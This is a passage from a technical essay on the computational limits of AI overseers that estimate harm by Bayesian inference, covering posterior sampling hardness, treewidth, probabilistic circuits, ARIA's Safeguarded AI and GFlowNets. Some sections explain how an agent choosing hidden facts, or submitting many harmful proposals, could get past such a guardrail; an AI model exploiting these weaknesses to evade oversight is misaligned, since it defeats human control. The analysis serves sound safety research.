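A stronger version of the theorem assumes a one-way function that takes exponential time to invert. Posterior sampling then takes time exponential in the number of measurements, and rejection sampling is close to the best possible method. The satisfiability algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026 rules out some candidates for this function. If a function's circuit has a number of gates proportional to its input length, inverting it translates into a formula with proportionally many variables, which the algorithm solves in subexponential time. Functions with larger circuits may still take exponential time to invert. The main theorem is unaffected because it assumes only that inversion takes superpolynomial time.

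Three of the same researchers, Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), have since called the hard distribution "adversarial, bizarre" in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, and they expect real images to behave much better. They prove that posterior sampling takes polynomial time if the distribution is log-concave, or nearly log-concave around a rough estimate that the algorithm already has. In the example above, a rough estimate of the whole sample would identify s, and the rest would be easy. The researchers suggest that the hardness may lie only in finding the right region.

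This helps someone sharpening a scan more than it helps an overseer, because most of an overseer's job is finding the right region, which means finding out which theories are plausible. An overseer's theories may also be less well behaved than images. For example, any detailed theory of a computer network that uses encryption contains functions that engineers chose because nobody knows how to invert them.

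In *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo*, Parulekar, Rout and colleagues (2025) keep the assumptions mild and weaken the goal. Their algorithm samples from a distribution close to the posterior for a slightly blurred prior. This distribution is also close to the true posterior in Fisher divergence, which mostly measures the shape of each peak and is insensitive to how much probability each peak holds. If each peak represents a theory, the probability it holds is that theory's posterior probability. The guarantee for the blurred prior does constrain these probabilities, but an overseer would have to know how much the blurring had changed them.

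A simple prior does not remove the difficulty either. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) starts from independent fair coins and conditions, in effect, on one very precise reading of a weighted sum. Suppose four pipes carry 3, 5, 8 and 10 litres a second when open, each is open with probability 1/2, and a meter on their shared outlet reads 13. Either the first and last pipes are open or the middle two are. With hundreds of pipes, finding even one combination that fits can be NP-hard. But this hardness requires astronomically large and precise numbers, which no real meter provides. When the numbers are small and whole, a standard method solves the pipe problem quickly.

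In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026), the same three researchers found that this kind of problem becomes tractable if we measure closeness to the original distribution differently. In one example, the original distribution has two equal peaks, at −2 and 2, and the goal is to favour values near 2. Reweighting, which is what Bayes' rule does, shrinks the peak at −2. The tractable alternative moves that peak to 0, a value that was improbable under the original distribution. An overseer that used this alternative would alter an unlikely theory when it should lower the theory's probability.

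Practical results are also mixed. According to *ReGuidance* (2025), current methods work remarkably well on highly redundant data, such as faces, but it is not hard to construct natural objectives on which they fail.

### Conditioning a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the text before it. Conditioning on how a text begins is easy because the model continues from there. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that conditioning on how a text ends can be #P-hard, even if the only requirement is that the text stops at a given length.

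In their proof, a model writes random bits that assign values to a formula's variables. It then stops if the assignment satisfies the formula and otherwise writes one more symbol. For the three-clause formula used earlier, the probability of stopping right after the third bit is 5/8 because five of the eight possible assignments satisfy it, so calculating that probability means counting solutions. Practical systems use heuristics such as reranking to avoid this calculation, and Pachet and Roy warn that users generally do not know which valid texts those heuristics can produce.

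The order in which a model generates text matters for the same reason. Arnon and colleagues show that if f is one-way, no efficient model that generates text from left to right, with no memory beyond the text itself, can accurately produce f(x) followed by x, though producing x first is easy. The theorem covers every such model, even one found with unlimited training. A model may therefore be unable to write down the evidence and then its hidden cause, even if it can easily simulate the evidence from the cause.

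These are constructed examples, but Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used ordinary user prompts in their benchmark, *PosteriorBench*. They had a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, generate 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts. They then tested how well various methods could sample only the responses showing some rare behaviour, such as profanity or an unexpected Chinese character. The behaviours had probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in ten.

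No method was accurate without using a lot of compute. Methods that only changed the prompt or adjusted the model's internal activations stopped improving much after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning on true examples kept improving but took about a million runs to catch up, and finding the examples required the sampling that these methods are meant to avoid. A better method may exist, and the benchmark covers only one small model. But nobody designed these tasks around one-way functions, so the results are some evidence that conditioning can be hard outside contrived cases.

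### Does a dangerous plan imply a tractable model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give a different reason for optimism. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably. If such a system is possible, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models are possible too.

This is plausible when the agent and the overseer have the same information. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) proves that a sequence can be predicted efficiently exactly when efficient programs can compress it well, piece by piece. It also constructs a single family of algorithms that succeeds whenever any efficient predictor does. So if an agent can efficiently predict what will happen from some data, an overseer with the same data can in principle do so too.

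The guarantee covers only a fixed level of accuracy, though. With the level set at 1 per cent, each predicted probability may be off by 0.01, and at one position in a hundred the prediction may be completely wrong. An algorithm could therefore meet the guarantee and still fail to predict a rare disaster. Hirahara and Nanashima add that the algorithm may be too slow to use in practice.

The argument weakens further when producing an outcome is easier than inferring it. Impagliazzo and Levin mention the difference between generating problems that are hard for someone else and generating problems that are hard for oneself. For example, someone who multiplies two primes already knows the factors that others would have to find. Similarly, an agent that chose a hidden setting can know what follows from it, while an overseer that sees only the visible result has to infer the setting.

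Suppose harm occurs only if 20 particular bits of a hidden setting are all 1, and the overseer cannot infer any of them. The overseer might treat the bits as coin flips and estimate the risk at about one in a million. This estimate is right on average if the setting is chosen by chance, but if the agent chose it, the true risk could be anything up to 1. Computational hardness therefore makes the estimate much less reliable when another system has selected the hidden facts. The overseer can include theories in which the agent chose the setting, but it then needs to assign them a probability.

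If the overseer also had the agent's private information, it could quickly check that the disclosed setting produces the observed readings and then simulate forwards. The argument from dangerous capability is therefore strongest for overseers that can require disclosure and block any action that comes without it.

Even with full disclosure, the argument does not cover every kind of harm. An agent can cause an accident without an accurate model, as when it bursts a water main because it doesn't know that a joint is cracked. Reliable action doesn't always depend on prediction either. A thermostat keeps a room warm by reacting to the temperature, without any model of the weather. Similarly, an agent that corrects its mistakes as it goes could reach a goal by a route that neither it nor the overseer could have predicted.

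### Refusing when the calculation fails

An overseer could block every action it cannot evaluate. Hardness would then make the overseer less useful but not less safe. Complexity theory has a similar idea, the errorless average-case algorithm, which may leave a small share of questions unanswered but never gives a wrong answer.

This depends on the overseer being able to tell when inference has failed. Some methods make failure obvious. An exact algorithm runs out of time, rejection sampling finds no runs that match the data, and a method that computes upper and lower bounds leaves a wide gap between them. With Markov chains and sequential Monte Carlo, failure can be invisible, as in the earlier examples.

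PosteriorBench shows why more samples from the same method may not reveal the problem. It scores each method on realism (whether its samples are probable under the true posterior) and coverage (whether it can produce everything that is probable under the true posterior). Xun and colleagues can estimate realism from the method's own samples if they know how common the behaviour is. To measure coverage, they need samples from the true posterior, which they have only because they drew a billion responses in advance. A guardrail depends on coverage, since a missing theory can make its estimate too low, but it will not normally have such samples to check against.

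The chance of an undetected failure also grows with each attempt an agent makes. If the overseer wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 10,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 harmful proposals has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The strong harm bound described earlier avoids this problem because it holds for all actions at once, but only if the overseer computes it exactly.

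Refusal has drawbacks even when it works perfectly. If a job takes 100 steps and the overseer refuses 1 per cent of steps independently, it allows the whole job only about 37 per cent of the time. Refusals may also be concentrated on new kinds of action, where an AI system could be most useful. Refusing can also be unsafe. If a water main has burst and the overseer leaves a valve open because it cannot evaluate closing it, the street floods. The designer therefore needs a fallback known to be acceptable in each situation, and some situations may not have one.

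### The same dispute in cognitive science

Cognitive scientists have had a similar argument about people. Many of them model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference, which is intractable in general. A common reply is that the brain only approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation alone does not make these models tractable. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which stays NP-hard even if any explanation above some fixed probability is acceptable.

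Approximate algorithms are often fast and accurate in practice, even though inference is intractable in the worst case. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the model covers every possible input, while the algorithms do well only on inputs for which the problem is tractable. They recommend identifying the restriction on inputs that makes the problem tractable and including it in the model. For example, even exact inference can be fast if the inputs are restricted to those with small treewidth, which means the variables are not too interconnected.

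Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, also rejects the claim that the mind is approximately Bayesian, arguing that it misuses the word "approximation". Another reply is that the brain is rational given its limited resources, which Levy accepts at most as a research method. This reply would not help an overseer anyway, because making the best possible use of a small computer does not bound the error in its harm estimate.

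People cope well with everyday life, which is evidence that everyday inputs are mostly tractable, but nobody has comparable evidence about the questions a capable agent will put to an overseer. An overseer's designers therefore have more reason than cognitive scientists to state the restriction on inputs explicitly and enforce it.

The restriction has to cover the theories as well as the questions. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) makes conditioning fast by allowing only requirements that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. Pachet and Roy's stopping rule is also such a requirement, yet conditioning on it is #P-hard for language models in general. Conditioning is easier for the diffusion model because it treats the tokens within each step as independent, whereas an ordinary language model's next token can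 depend on all the preceding text.

Restricting the theories limits what they can express. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) notes that models simple enough for fast conditioning are fundamentally less expressive than language models. But if a program can quickly check whether a theory and a question satisfy the restriction, the overseer can tell before it starts whether it can compute the answer, and refuse if it can't.

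## Restrict the world model so that inference is fast

Designers can avoid much of this hardness by allowing only theories for which exact inference is fast. The usual method is to limit treewidth, which measures how far the graph of dependencies between variables is from a tree. They can also restrict the numbers in the probability tables, or model only part of the world. Any of these restrictions may exclude the true theory.

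### Eliminating one variable at a time

Suppose a cold snap can shift the ground, shifting ground can crack a joint in the water main, and a cracked joint can make the main burst. A cold snap has probability 0.2. The ground shifts with probability 0.5 in a cold snap and 0.1 otherwise. The joint cracks with probability 0.3 if the ground shifts and 0.05 otherwise. The main bursts with probability 0.6 if the joint cracks and 0.001 otherwise.

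Brute force would go through all eight combinations of weather, ground and joint. Variable elimination sums out one variable at a time. The probability that the ground shifts is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. After this step, the program no longer needs the weather. The probability of a crack is then 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.82 × 0.05 = 0.095, and the probability of a burst is about 0.058. A chain of 300 such links takes 300 short steps.

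Loops make the tables bigger. Suppose operators also raise the pressure on half of all cold-snap days and a tenth of other days. A cracked joint now bursts with probability 0.9 under high pressure and 0.4 under normal pressure. For a sound joint, the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001, respectively. Because the weather affects both the ground and the pressure, summing it out leaves a four-entry table, with one entry for each combination of ground and pressure. Summing out the ground leaves a table for joint and pressure, and summing out those two gives a burst probability of about 0.051. Each step involves three variables at once.

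A junction tree organizes the same calculation so that the program can reuse it. Its nodes are clusters of variables, here {weather, ground, pressure}, {ground, pressure, joint} and {pressure, joint, burst}. Neighbouring clusters exchange tables over the variables they share. After one pass in each direction, the program has the probability of every variable. To condition on data, it sets the entries that contradict the data to zero and repeats the passes. This takes no extra work when the data are rare, whereas rejection sampling becomes very slow.

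The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster, when the clusters are chosen to make that size as small as possible. It is 1 for the chain and 2 for the network with the loop. A poor order of elimination can make the tables much larger than necessary. If one pump affects 20 valves, summing out the pump first creates a table with about a million entries, but summing out the valves first never involves more than two variables at a time. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, although simple heuristics often find a good one. Once a program has an order, it can calculate how much computation inference will take before starting.

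For n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, inference takes roughly n × 2^(w+1) steps. With 1,000 variables and a treewidth of 10, that is about two million steps. With a treewidth of 40, it is about 2 × 10¹⁵, which would take 25 days at a billion steps a second, and the largest table could have two trillion entries.

Engineers commonly limit the number of parents per variable to keep treewidth low, as Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) note in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*. This helps but doesn't guarantee low treewidth. For example, if a town's pipes follow a grid of 40 streets by 40 streets, a network with one variable per junction can have no more than two parents per variable and still have a treewidth of at least 40.

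### Is low treewidth necessary?

*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) shows that other properties of a network's shape are very unlikely to make inference fast when treewidth is high. Under two assumptions, for any sequence of shapes with ever higher treewidth, no algorithm can handle every choice of probability tables in time polynomial in the treewidth. This holds even for the sequence that is easiest for inference, and even if all the variables are binary.

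The proof starts from planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing lines and on which inference is already NP-hard. Deleting nodes and links and merging neighbours can turn a large enough grid into any planar network, and can turn any network with high enough treewidth into a large grid. Probability tables can imitate these operations. A table of ones makes a link irrelevant, and a table that allows only equal values merges two variables. A fast algorithm for the supposedly easy shapes with high treewidth would therefore solve the hard planar problems too.

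One assumption was that the treewidth needed to guarantee a g × g grid grows only polynomially with g. Chekuri and Chuzhoy (2013) proved this in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem*, with an exponent of 98. *A Polynomial-Time Sixth-Power Excluded Grid Theorem* (2026) reduces the exponent to 6, apart from logarithmic factors. The other assumption, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and still unproved, is that polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP even with advice that depends only on the length of the input. The proof uses this advice to locate the grid.

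*New Limits of Treewidth-based Tractability in Optimization* (Faenza, Muñoz and Pokutta, 2018) extends the result to approximate optimization, where a solution may slightly violate the constraints. Instead of the assumption about advice, it assumes that randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. It also requires a polynomial-time program that generates the shapes.

These theorems describe what happens as treewidth grows without limit, so they do not establish whether inference in a particular network is hard. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sixth-power bound guarantees a 10 × 10 grid only when the treewidth reaches about a million. A designer whose network has a treewidth of 40 should try several inference methods before giving up on it.

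Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag gave a sharper bound for Bayesian networks. They translated constraint problems into networks, raising the treewidth by at most three, and concluded that the exponent of the running time must grow almost in proportion to treewidth. But this conclusion assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI disproved in October 2026. The translation is still valid, and if the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ, it implies the weaker result that no algorithm for variables with any number of values can keep the exponent of the network's size fixed as treewidth grows. A sharper bound by Chandrasekaran and colleagues also relied on the hypothesis, but their main result does not.

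All these results concern algorithms that must work for any probability tables. Restricting the tables can make inference fast at any treewidth. For example, if the unknowns are 300 fair coins and each observation reports whether some group of coins shows an even number of heads, the observations form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve in a fraction of a second however much the groups overlap.

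### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit describes a distribution as a network of sums and products. Its inputs are distributions over single variables. Product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take weighted averages. A circuit can exploit patterns in the tables as well as the shape of the network.

The three theories about the water main make a small circuit. For each theory, a product node multiplies the probability of normal readings by the probability of a burst. A sum node then averages the three products, using the priors as weights. The probability of normal readings followed by a burst is

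0.5 × 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0148

To sum over the cases where the main bursts and where it doesn't, the program replaces each burst probability with 1 and evaluates the circuit again, which gives 0.54. Dividing 0.0148 by 0.54 gives 0.027, the posterior predictive probability of harm from the original table. Two passes are enough to answer any conditional question of this kind if the circuit meets the first two conditions below.

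| Condition | What it requires | What it makes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness and decomposability | All inputs to a sum cover the same variables, and inputs to a product share none | The probability of any partial setting, and so any conditional probability |
| Determinism, in addition | For any complete setting, at most one input to each sum is above zero | The most probable complete setting |
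| Compatibility between two circuits | Both divide up the variables in the same way | The probability, under one circuit, of an event that the other describes |

Decomposability lets the program sum over each variable separately, at the inputs, because the sum of a product equals the product of the sums when the factors share no variables. The computations in the first two rows take time proportional to the size of the circuit. The third, which suits an overseer whose definition of harm is also a circuit, takes time proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes.

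None of these conditions makes it easy to search for the most cautious theory while summing over the details, which is NP-hard even on polytrees. Such a search is tractable when treewidth is low, each variable has few values, and the best setting has a high probability (Kwisthout 2015). The water main example meets the last condition once the overseer adds harm to the evidence, because theory C then has 81 per cent of the probability. The condition would fail if thousands of theories could each explain the harm about equally well.

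Any distribution over yes-or-no variables has a circuit, but the circuit may be too large to build. A network of n variables with treewidth w has a circuit of roughly n × 2^w nodes, and the circuit can be much smaller if the entries in the network's tables follow a regular pattern. For example, a table that records whether an even number of 300 valves are open links all 300 valves, which makes the treewidth large, but a circuit needs only a few nodes per valve to track whether the count so far is odd or even.

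Other distributions have no small circuit. In 2014 Simone Bova, Florent Capelli, Stefan Mengel and Friedrich Slivovsky proved that some short formulas need exponentially large decomposable circuits, whether or not P equals NP. In the same year James Martens and Venkatesh Medabalimi showed that a smooth, decomposable circuit can need exponential size even for a distribution where inference is easy. One example is the distribution in which every way of connecting all the junctions in a pipe network without a loop is equally likely. A standard formula quickly gives the probability that a particular pipe is in use.

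Recent methods for controlling language models therefore combine the two kinds of model. A small tractable model estimates how likely each continuation is to meet a given requirement, and a large language model supplies the text. An overseer could do something similar, but its harm estimates would be only as accurate as the small model.

### The restrictions in guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose several restrictions on world models, partly for speed and partly so that people can inspect the result. The simplest is to work in a narrow domain. Engineers already write models by hand for environments they know or control, as with aircraft controllers. The model needs only enough detail for the safety specification. Early applications could include a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A narrow domain has fewer variables, though they can still depend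 heavily on one another.

Another proposal is to build the model from modules, much as physicists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. This can keep treewidth low. Suppose a water network has 50 districts with 20 yes-or-no variables each, including those it shares with its neighbours, and the districts form a tree. Going through every combination of values within each district takes about 52 million steps in total. Anything that affects all the districts adds a variable to each one and doubles the work. Ten such influences, such as the weather, the power supply and a software update, would multiply the work by 1,024.

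Language models could also write the theories as probabilistic programs, an approach that Dalrymple and colleagues expect to scale well because AI does most of the work. They consider predictive accuracy the main challenge. Delgrange (2026) proposes a related agenda in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, in which a language model writes a program in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, and a verifier checks it against the specification. The language model then revises the program, the agent gathers new experience, and the cycle repeats.

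Writing world models in a language like PRISM doesn't guarantee fast inference, even though such a language is more limited than a general programming language. A verifier can check a finite model in time polynomial in the number of states, but a short program with 300 yes-or-no variables can have 2³⁰⁰ states. Delgrange acknowledges that exploring large state spaces takes too much computation for current methods to be practical in open-ended domains. An overseer would have to limit the programs' treewidth or size as well as their language.

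For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. Suppose nobody knows how likely an operator is to open a relief valve in time. If the risk of a burst is 0.0001 when the operator does and 0.02 when the operator doesn't, the harm bound is 0.02.

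This avoids predicting people, but it replaces a sum with a search for the worst case. Fifty people with two possible behaviours each have 2⁵⁰ joint behaviours. The search is fast in a model with few states if each person's behaviour may depend on the full state, including facts the person couldn't know. Ruling out behaviour that depends on such facts gives a tighter bound but can make the search intractable. Cassio de Campos and Fabio Cozman proved in 2005 that finding the highest probability over sets of probability tables is NP-hard even on polytrees.

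### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents (ARIA, 2025). The gatekeeper would combine a formal world model and safety specifications with machine-learning components that propose policies and produce guarantees.

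The programme has since narrowed its applications and made its tools more general. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part, and the £18 million set aside for that went to tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The programme also dropped a planned second phase of applications in cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical processes, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann, the current director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the initial focus is now cybersecurity and that the programme will finish at the end of 2027.

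One of these tools is a common language for models that mix software, physical processes, chance and unknown behaviour. Ammann wants it to cover state spaces that are neither finite nor discrete, and to represent both probabilities and sets of possibilities. Such a language can express more theories, but this tends to make inference harder. To keep verification practical, the programme relies on certificates that may be hard for AI systems to produce but that a small, trusted program can check with little computation.

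For instance, suppose that each minute the pressure in a main rises one level with probability 1/3 and falls one with probability 2/3. The main bursts at level 10, and the job ends safely at level 0. A certificate could assign the value 2^(x−10) to level x. A program can check that this value equals 1 at level 10 and that its expected value never rises. By Ville's inequality, the starting value is then an upper bound on the probability of a burst. From level 3, the bound is 0.0078 and the exact probability is 0.0068. The program checks one equation per level and doesn't have to add up the probabilities of all possible histories.

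ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on certificates of this type. A certificate applies to the model given to the checker, so an overseer with several theories needs a certificate for each theory or one that covers them all.

The programme has also produced models of physical operations. A team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes. But software is an easier place to start, because engineers can read the program they want to verify. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Proving software correct has historically been much harder for larger systems, and the programme hopes AI will change this.

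### When the restricted class leaves out the truth

If the restricted class does not contain the true theory, realizability fails. With independent data, the posterior then generally concentrates on the theory in the class with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. That theory may predict ordinary observations well and still badly understate harm.

Suppose a pipe has two relief valves and bursts on any day when both stick. Each valve sticks on one day in 1,000, usually because the same grit gets into both, and the probability that both stick on a given day is 0.0009. To keep inference fast, the designers admit only theories in which the valves fail independently. The closest such theory has the correct probability for each valve, 0.001, so it puts the probability that both stick at 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is 1/900 of the true probability.

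The theory predicts the daily observations almost as well as the true theory does, giving each one a probability only 0.7 per cent lower on geometric average. In 72 per cent of years the valves never stick on the same day, so the problem may not show up in the records. More data only make the overseer more confident in this theory, because no other theory in the class fits better. Even if the class included the true theory, with a prior 2²⁰ times smaller than its rival's, it would take nearly six years of daily data on average for the two to become equally probable.

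Fault-tree analysis, a standard engineering method that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, often relies on the same assumption. They give the example of two redundant components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/n. If the failures are independent, the components fail together at a rate of at most 1/n², but a shared cause can make the real rate almost as high as 1/n.

Adding one variable for grit, with an arrow to each valve, gives a network of treewidth 1 that can represent the true risk. With ten shared causes that each affect 990 valves, the treewidth is 10, and inference still takes only about two million steps. The designers therefore don't need to allow every possible dependency, but they do need to think of the ones that matter, because fast, exact inference on a network without grit will give the wrong risk.

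Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had left out. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about learned models. Two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. A model trained to predict rewards can drop that fact without losing accuracy, so high predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

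### Overestimating on purpose

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to describe the world exactly. Where feasible, it should allow for more effects than can really occur, so that any error is on the side of caution. In the two-valve example, an overseer could avoid assuming anything about how the failures are related. The valves can't both stick more often than either one does, so the risk of a burst is at most 0.001. This bound is barely above the true risk of 0.0009, and finding it takes no inference.

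The same approach works for a long list of dangerous combinations. Adding up their probabilities gives an upper bound on the probability of harm, however much the combinations overlap, so addition replaces a #P-hard counting problem. But with 500 pairs of valves and a bound of 0.001 for each pair, the total is 0.5. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would block the action even if one patch of grit caused nearly all the failures and the true risk were close to 0.001. Reducing the overestimate requires a model of how the failures are related, which brings back the inference problem.

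Overestimating harm within each theory is safe, because it can only raise the average over theories. But simplifying a model also changes how well each theory fits the data, and the estimate falls if this shifts posterior weight towards theories that predict less harm. A designer who simplifies the likelihoods must therefore check separately that the errors do not favour those theories.

A cautious model must also include everything that could happen. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves that, given a set of possible worlds, the most permissive sound guard allows an event only if it is acceptable in every world that belongs to the set and fits the observations. Adding worlds to the set can never make this guard allow more. But the guarantee holds only if the set includes every world that can arise. The guard cannot check this, so someone has to establish it from knowledge of the domain.

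In Delgrange's example of a missing possibility, a warehouse robot trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain no forklifts there. To prevent a collision, the verifier would have to mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it. Delgrange wants such markings to update as the robot learns, but says current estimates of model error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment.

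If an agent may run arbitrary programs, an algorithmic guardrail that blocks every dangerous program must also block some safe ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this for cases where a program's danger depends only on what it does, and where some programs are dangerous and others safe. The theorem does not apply to an agent that can only choose from a fixed list of valve settings, because engineers could in principle assess every setting in advance.

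## Train a network to estimate the posterior

A designer can keep a rich class of theories and train a neural network to estimate the posterior. This is called amortized inference, and Bengio's designs depend on it. Training is slow, but the trained network can then answer each query quickly.

### Learning from simulated data

The simplest version needs a prior and a program that can simulate data under any theory. Training repeats four steps:

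1. Draw a theory from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset under that theory.
3. Run the network on the dataset to get a probability for each theory.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly, to raise the probability of the theory that produced the dataset.

Suppose the program simulates 10,000 months of readings for the water main. About 5,400 of the months are normal, including about 4,000 from theory A (the sound pipe), 1,200 from B (corroded) and 200 from C (cracked). The network receives the same input for every normal month, so it gets the best score by returning the frequencies 0.741, 0.222 and 0.037. These are the posteriors Bayes' rule gave in the original table, and the network reaches them without computing the sum in the denominator.

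In this example, a program could count how often each theory comes up. With 300 yes-or-no questions, hardly any theory comes up twice, so the network has to generalize from similar cases. It also can't output a separate probability for each of the 2³⁰⁰ theories, but it can answer the questions in sequence, giving each answer a probability that depends on the data and the earlier answers. The product of these 300 probabilities is its estimate of the whole theory's probability.

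The quantity that training minimizes is

loss = − average of log q(τ | D)

where q(τ | D) is the network's probability for the theory τ that produced the data D, and the average runs over simulated pairs. This loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the network's answer. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the lowest possible loss belongs to a network that returns the exact posterior for every dataset the simulator can produce.

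Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, call the underlying property average optimality. The rule that is best for each dataset separately is also best on average, as long as every dataset has some weight in the average. But a real network never quite reaches the minimum loss, so how much weight each dataset has matters a great deal. A dataset that turns up once in a million simulations has almost no effect on the loss, however wrong the network's answer to it is. Errors on improbable theories also have little effect. If a theory's posterior probability is one in a million and the network's estimate is ten times too low, the loss on that dataset rises by about 0.0000014, which the random noise of training would hide.

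Amortization saves time when the same kind of question comes up many times. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues cite a NASA satellite that takes about a million light spectra a day, each needing its own estimate of carbon dioxide. In the applications they review, training took between a few minutes and a few hours, and the network was then typically at least a hundred times faster than the older methods. If an older method takes a minute per dataset and training takes three hours, such a network saves time overall after about 182 datasets. An overseer that checks every action could reach that number on its first day.

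Most such networks work for only one statistical model and must be retrained for another. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained a single network that takes a description of the model as part of its input. It handles different priors, likelihoods and numbers of unknowns, and its answers are competitive with those of a standard MCMC program while using much less computation per question. A network that accepts different models is closer to what an overseer needs, because the overseer's theories will change. But this one returns only Gaussian (bell-shaped) posteriors, which have a single peak.

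### Generative flow networks

*GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) describes generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, as networks that learn to sample objects with probability proportional to a reward. For Bayesian inference, the reward of a theory τ is its unnormalized posterior, the prior times the likelihood of the data D, or R(τ) = P(τ) · P(D | τ). Training a GFlowNet requires a way to compute this reward for any one theory, but it does not require simulated datasets.

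One reason to train a network is that an MCMC chain can get stuck at one peak of the posterior. A GFlowNet builds every theory from scratch, piece by piece, so two consecutive draws can land on different peaks. If the peaks share a pattern, the network may also learn to reach peaks it never visited in training.

As a toy example, suppose a pipe may have two faults, corrosion and a crack. The network starts with an empty list of faults. At each step it adds a fault or stops, and it has to stop once it has added both. Before training, it picks each available option with equal probability.

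| Theory | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Frequency before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.08 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Corrosion only | 0.04 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Crack only | 0.02 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Both faults | 0.02 | 1/8 | 1/3 |

There are two ways to build the theory with both faults, because either fault can come first. A training method that ignored this would count that theory's reward twice. Malkin and colleagues dealt with the problem in *Trajectory Balance* (2022), which introduced one of the standard losses for GFlowNets:

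loss(path) = ( log [ Z · P_F(path) / ( R(τ) · P_B(path | τ) ) ] )²

P_F(path) is the probability that the network follows a given path, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. P_B(path | τ) divides each theory's reward among the paths that lead to it. Here it can be 1/2 for each order of the two faults. Z is a single number that the network also learns.

Suppose Z is already correct at 0.16, the sum of the four rewards. For the path that adds corrosion and then a crack, the numerator before training is 0.16 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.027, and the denominator is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01. The loss is about 0.96, and training lowers it by making the path less probable. The trained network stops at once with probability 1/2, adds corrosion with probability 5/16 and adds a crack with probability 3/16. After corrosion it adds a crack with probability 1/5, and after a crack it adds corrosion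 with probability 1/3. The numerator for this path is then 0.16 × 5/16 × 1/5 = 0.01, so the loss is zero. Adding up the two orders gives the theory with both faults a probability of 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, which equals its reward divided by Z, 0.02/0.16.

The general proof assumes that the loss is zero on every path, so Z · P_F = R · P_B on each one. For any theory τ, the values of P_B over the paths leading to it add up to 1, so summing over those paths shows that the network samples τ with probability R(τ)/Z. These probabilities also add up to 1, so Z must be the sum of the rewards of all the theories. This sum is the denominator of Bayes' rule, which the weak harm bound needs and which is #P-hard to compute in general.

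The proof needs zero loss on *every* path, but training visits only some of them. Suppose the toy network has never added a crack. It could learn Z = 0.12, stop at once with probability 2/3, and otherwise add corrosion and stop. The loss is then exactly zero on both paths it uses, even though the two theories it never samples hold a quarter of the posterior. GFlowNet researchers call this missing a mode, and the training loss does not reveal it.

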